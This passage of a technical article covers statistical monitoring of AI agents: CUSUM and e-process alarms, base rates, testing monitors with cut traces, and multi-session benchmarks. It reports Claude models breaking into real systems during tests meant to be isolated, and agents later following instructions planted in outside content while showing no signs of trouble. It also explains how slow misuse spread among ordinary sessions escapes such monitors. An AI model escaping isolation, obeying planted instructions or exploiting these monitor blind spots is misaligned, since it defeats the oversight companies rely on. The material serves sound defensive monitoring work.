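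A longer delay occurred because a search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found the transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. A monitor can't detect anything in records it never receives, so any report of its results should include the share of the agents' activity it covered.

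### Trading delay against false alarms

A monitor that adds up weak evidence can wait for more of it before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but gives misuse more time. With CUSUM, Page's rule for adding up session scores, this trade is easy to calculate. Let h be the alarm threshold and D the average score of a session with misuse. If the scores reflect the true probabilities and the sessions are independent, there are on average at least eʰ sessions between false alarms. Once misuse begins, the total rises by about D per session, so the alarm comes after roughly h ÷ D sessions. Together these give

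delay ≈ ln(average number of sessions between false alarms) ÷ D.

By Lorden's result, no other rule can do much better than this when false alarms are rare. With 40 sessions a day, the formula gives:

| Average time between false alarms | Threshold h | Delay with strong evidence (D = 0.8) | Delay with weak evidence (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.1 | 9 sessions, or 5 hours | 71 sessions, or 1.8 days |
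| 10 months | 9.4 | 12 sessions, or 7 hours | 94 sessions, or 2.3 days |
| 100 months | 11.7 | 15 sessions, or 9 hours | 117 sessions, or 2.9 days |

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds the same delay, about three sessions with strong evidence and 23 with weak evidence. Improving the scores helps more than lowering the threshold, because raising D from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the delay to an eighth without adding false alarms.

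The formula assumes that every session after the start involves misuse. If only one session in ten involves misuse and scores 0.8, while the other nine score −0.5, the average is −0.37. The total then keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm may never go off. Detecting slow misuse hidden in ordinary work therefore requires a monitor that selects the suspicious sessions before adding up their scores.

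R1 to R3 don't involve this trade-off. One more payment record settles whether the total exceeds 10,000 euros, so waiting longer would not make the verdict more reliable. Errors there come from missing events or lost state, and the company can reduce them without extra delay.

### Tests that stay valid however long one watches

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, but it will eventually raise one. For a serious step such as suspending a customer, a company may want to limit the probability that an innocent agent ever triggers an alarm. An ordinary statistical test can't provide this limit if the company repeats it after every session, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

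*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the problem in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A common test, set to a 5% error rate and repeated at every observation, raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some of its apparent detections came before the change. A test designed for continuous use raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and still detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes, depending on the dataset and the type of change.

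That test uses an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is behaving normally. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each session. Formally, as *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) defines it, the stake M is never negative and satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ 1

for every rule τ for deciding when to stop, as long as the agent really is behaving normally. In other words, nobody can expect to profit from these bets by choosing a clever moment to quit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that M ever reaches 1/α to at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever wrongly flagging a normal agent, whether it watches for a week or ten years.

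The simplest e-process multiplies the stake by the probability ratio used in CUSUM's score. With an average score of 0.8, the stake reaches 100 after about six sessions. But it lacks CUSUM's floor at zero, so a long record of good behaviour can delay the alarm considerably.

Dividing the stake among possible starting dates largely solves this. For example, the monitor can reserve a share of 1 ÷ (k(k + 1)) for misuse that starts in session k, since these shares add up to 1. Misuse that starts in the first session then triggers an alarm after about seven sessions. If it starts a month later, in session 1,200, the reserved share is so small that the alarm takes about 24 sessions, or 14 hours. The delay grows with later starts because the guarantee covers the agent's whole life. A company that finds this too slow can start a new test each month and accept a 1% risk per agent-month.

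*E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea to single agent runs. After each step, a separate model scores the run so far, and the test uses those scores to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. The paper points out that calibrating the scores well does not by itself control false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the limit of 1/α can be too cautious for runs of limited length. A threshold chosen from past data catches more failures, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, because the past data may be unrepresentative.

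All these guarantees depend on a correct description of normal behaviour. If the company opens a second warehouse, the purchasing agent's ordinary work changes and the stake may grow quickly. An alarm would then correctly indicate a change, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

### When misuse is rare

Even an impressive monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose misuse occurs in one of every 10,000 agent-months. The monitor detects 85% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless agent-months. In a million agent-months:

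- 100 involve misuse, and the monitor flags 85 of them;
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

Only 85 of the 10,084 alarms are correct, or 0.8%. Perfect detection would raise that to just 1%, so further improvement has to come from the false alarms:

| Harmless agent-months flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 85 | 0.8% |
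| 0.1% | 1,000 | 85 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 85 | 46% |

A second check can have the same effect as a better monitor. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones. About 77 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 43% are correct, but the reviewers dismiss eight or nine real cases that the monitor caught. The second check only works if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the monitor. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing would take about 2,500 hours.

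After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched for others in this way. A first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 767,000 hours at five minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

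Rarity also makes the 85% detection rate hard to measure, because a company with 1,000 agents would see about one real case a year. The company can instead plant known violations in copies of recorded traffic and count how many the monitor finds. With 100 planted violations, a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The result applies only to violations like the planted ones.

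### Cutting one trace in many places

Measures from live operation show how often a monitor fails but not always why. To find out whether boundaries cause the errors, a company can run the monitor on the same recorded trace twice, once whole and once with cuts, and compare the verdicts without labeling any events. The events are identical in both runs, so if the monitor is deterministic, any difference comes from the cuts.

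The position of the cut matters a great deal. The table uses the 30-day trace of the purchasing agent and a faulty monitor that loses its state at one cut:

| Rule | Cuts that expose the fault | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| R1, first payment | Between the approval on day 3 and the payment on day 4 | 2% |
| R2 | Between the payments on day 4 and day 9 | 17% |
| R3 | In the 72 hours after the agent creates the login | 10% |
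| R4 | Between saving the file on day 17 and emailing it on day 24 | 23% |

A cut on day 10 exposes none of these faults, so a test that used only that cut would pass a monitor with no lasting memory. Random cuts are better but inefficient, since fifty runs with one random cut each would still have a 31% chance of missing the fault in R1.

A fuller test has these steps:

1. Choose traces with real timestamps that last longer than the longest time window. For each rule, include one trace that keeps it and one that breaks it.
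2. Run the monitor on each whole trace and save every verdict with its time. Check these verdicts against the known answers, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong verdict with and without cuts.
3. Repeat the run with one cut at a time, after every event if the trace is short enough. Use each kind of boundary that the agent will meet, including restarts, handoffs and compaction.
4. Move cuts across each deadline. For R3, stop the monitor one minute before the 72 hours run out and restart it one minute, one hour and one day afterwards. Deliver some events late or twice.
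5. Fill the memory. Between a trigger and its deadline, add harmless events from thousands of invented suppliers until the monitor reaches its storage limit.
6. Increase the ordinary traffic around the planted violations to ten and then a hundred times its original volume.
7. Test on families of rules that nobody used to build or adjust the monitor.

Single cuts are enough if the company also compares the monitor's stored state after each one. If the reloaded state always matches the uncut run's state, the monitor continues as it would have without the cut, and a second cut adds no new risk. Comparing only verdicts is weaker, because a lost approval doesn't affect any verdict until the next payment. A monitor that rewrites its memory as a summary never reloads the same state, so it also needs runs with dozens of cuts to show whether small losses build up.

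Monitors based on language models can give different verdicts on the same input, so they also need a comparison between two uncut runs. If those runs disagree on 2% of verdicts, and a cut run and an uncut run disagree on 5%, the cuts account for only about three percentage points.

Sun and colleagues' study of tasks split among accounts offers a careful example to follow for the last two steps. They varied the number of ordinary requests for the same kinds of help from 1 to almost 27 per attack request. They also divided 82 families of related tasks into four groups: 30 for training defences, 20 for letting attackers adapt, 12 for setting thresholds and 20 for the final test. They then used another 11 independent families to test whether the results carried over. For the purchasing agent, a team could treat approvals, spending limits, deadlines and data flows as the families, adjust its monitor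 on the first two and test it on the others.

### What counts as passing

For an exact rule such as R1, R2 or R3, the monitor should give the same verdicts in every cut run as in the uncut run. Any difference is a failure, because the calculation has only one right answer. Alarms should also come at the same time, except that a monitor that was off when a deadline passed may report the breach as soon as it restarts, and that report should give the original time of the breach. When memory is full, the monitor may return "undecided" or raise the kinds of false alarm its designers chose to accept, but it should never report "satisfied" for an obligation whose records it has lost.

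Monitors that judge content can't meet such a standard, so the company has to set limits before the test. It might require fewer than one false alarm per 100 agent-days and detection of at least 80% of planted violations before the third harmful step. The error rate after a boundary should be no higher than at other times, apart from chance variation. A monitor that misses any of these limits on the held-out families has failed. When a threshold chosen in advance exceeded their limits in the final test, Sun and colleagues reported the excess and marked the result unusable instead of choosing a better threshold.

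A large number of runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Replaying one trace with 1,000 different cuts thoroughly tests how the monitor handles that trace, but is weak evidence of how it handles other kinds of work. Sun and colleagues calculated their uncertainty from families of related tasks, rather than counting replays of the same tasks as independent evidence. If a monitor catches the violations in all 20 held-out families, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would catch those in at least 86% of similar families, however many runs each family contributed.

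### Benchmarks that span sessions

Few public benchmarks cover more than one session, and those that do mostly test attacks. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an instruction from an untrusted source can influence an agent after the source is gone. In the first session, the agent meets the instruction in outside content and may store it as a standing rule. The researchers then remove the content, keep the agent's memory, and start a new session with an ordinary task. They check whether the agent's decision in that task follows the stored rule. In one example, an expense summary names the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement.

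Among agents that had stored a planted instruction from outside content, 59% to 76% later followed it, depending on the software and model. On average, 56% followed it while completing the ordinary task and showing no sign of trouble, such as loops or contradictions. A monitor that looked only for such signs in the second session would therefore miss more than half of the agents that had stored the instruction. Checking the agent's memory would also miss some cases. In a smaller test with images on web pages, some agents followed the planted instruction even though the memory check had found no stored rule.

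The benchmark also tests how the effect changes with distance, measured in sessions rather than time. After four unrelated sessions, the share of agents that followed a rule they had originally stored fell from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with another. Four sessions are very few for an agent that has 40 a day.

The 288 cases come from 24 templates in 12 settings each. Wang and colleagues ran every case three times in each of four configurations, for 3,456 runs. They acknowledge that their confidence intervals treat these runs as independent, although many share a template. The true uncertainty is probably larger. They measured how agents behave, so a company that wanted to measure detection and false alarms would have to add a monitor and a set of harmless stored preferences.

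*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* tests monitors. It links each attack to one of seven kinds of identity and defines the violation as an exact condition, so the right answer doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Its 14 harmless cases are too few to estimate a rare false-alarm rate, because a monitor that passed all of them could still wrongly flag about 19% of such cases.

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they count false alarms in different units. Sun and colleagues count blocked requests, and Brown and colleagues count conversations with a refusal. If the purchasing agent has 40 conversations a day, the clustering monitor's lowest published rate of 1.47% would mean about 0.6 false alarms per agent-day, or 18 a month. This assumes that the agent's conversations resemble the coding and browsing in the test.

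These benchmarks also focus on harmful acts and leave out duties that an agent fails to perform. A benchmark for R3 would need an agent that runs for several days of real or simulated time, creates obligations with deadlines and is sometimes idle when they expire. It would restart the monitor separately from the agent and record approvals and clock times, which the older attack collections lack. Companies could build much of it by splitting their own logs of a month of ordinary work at the right points.
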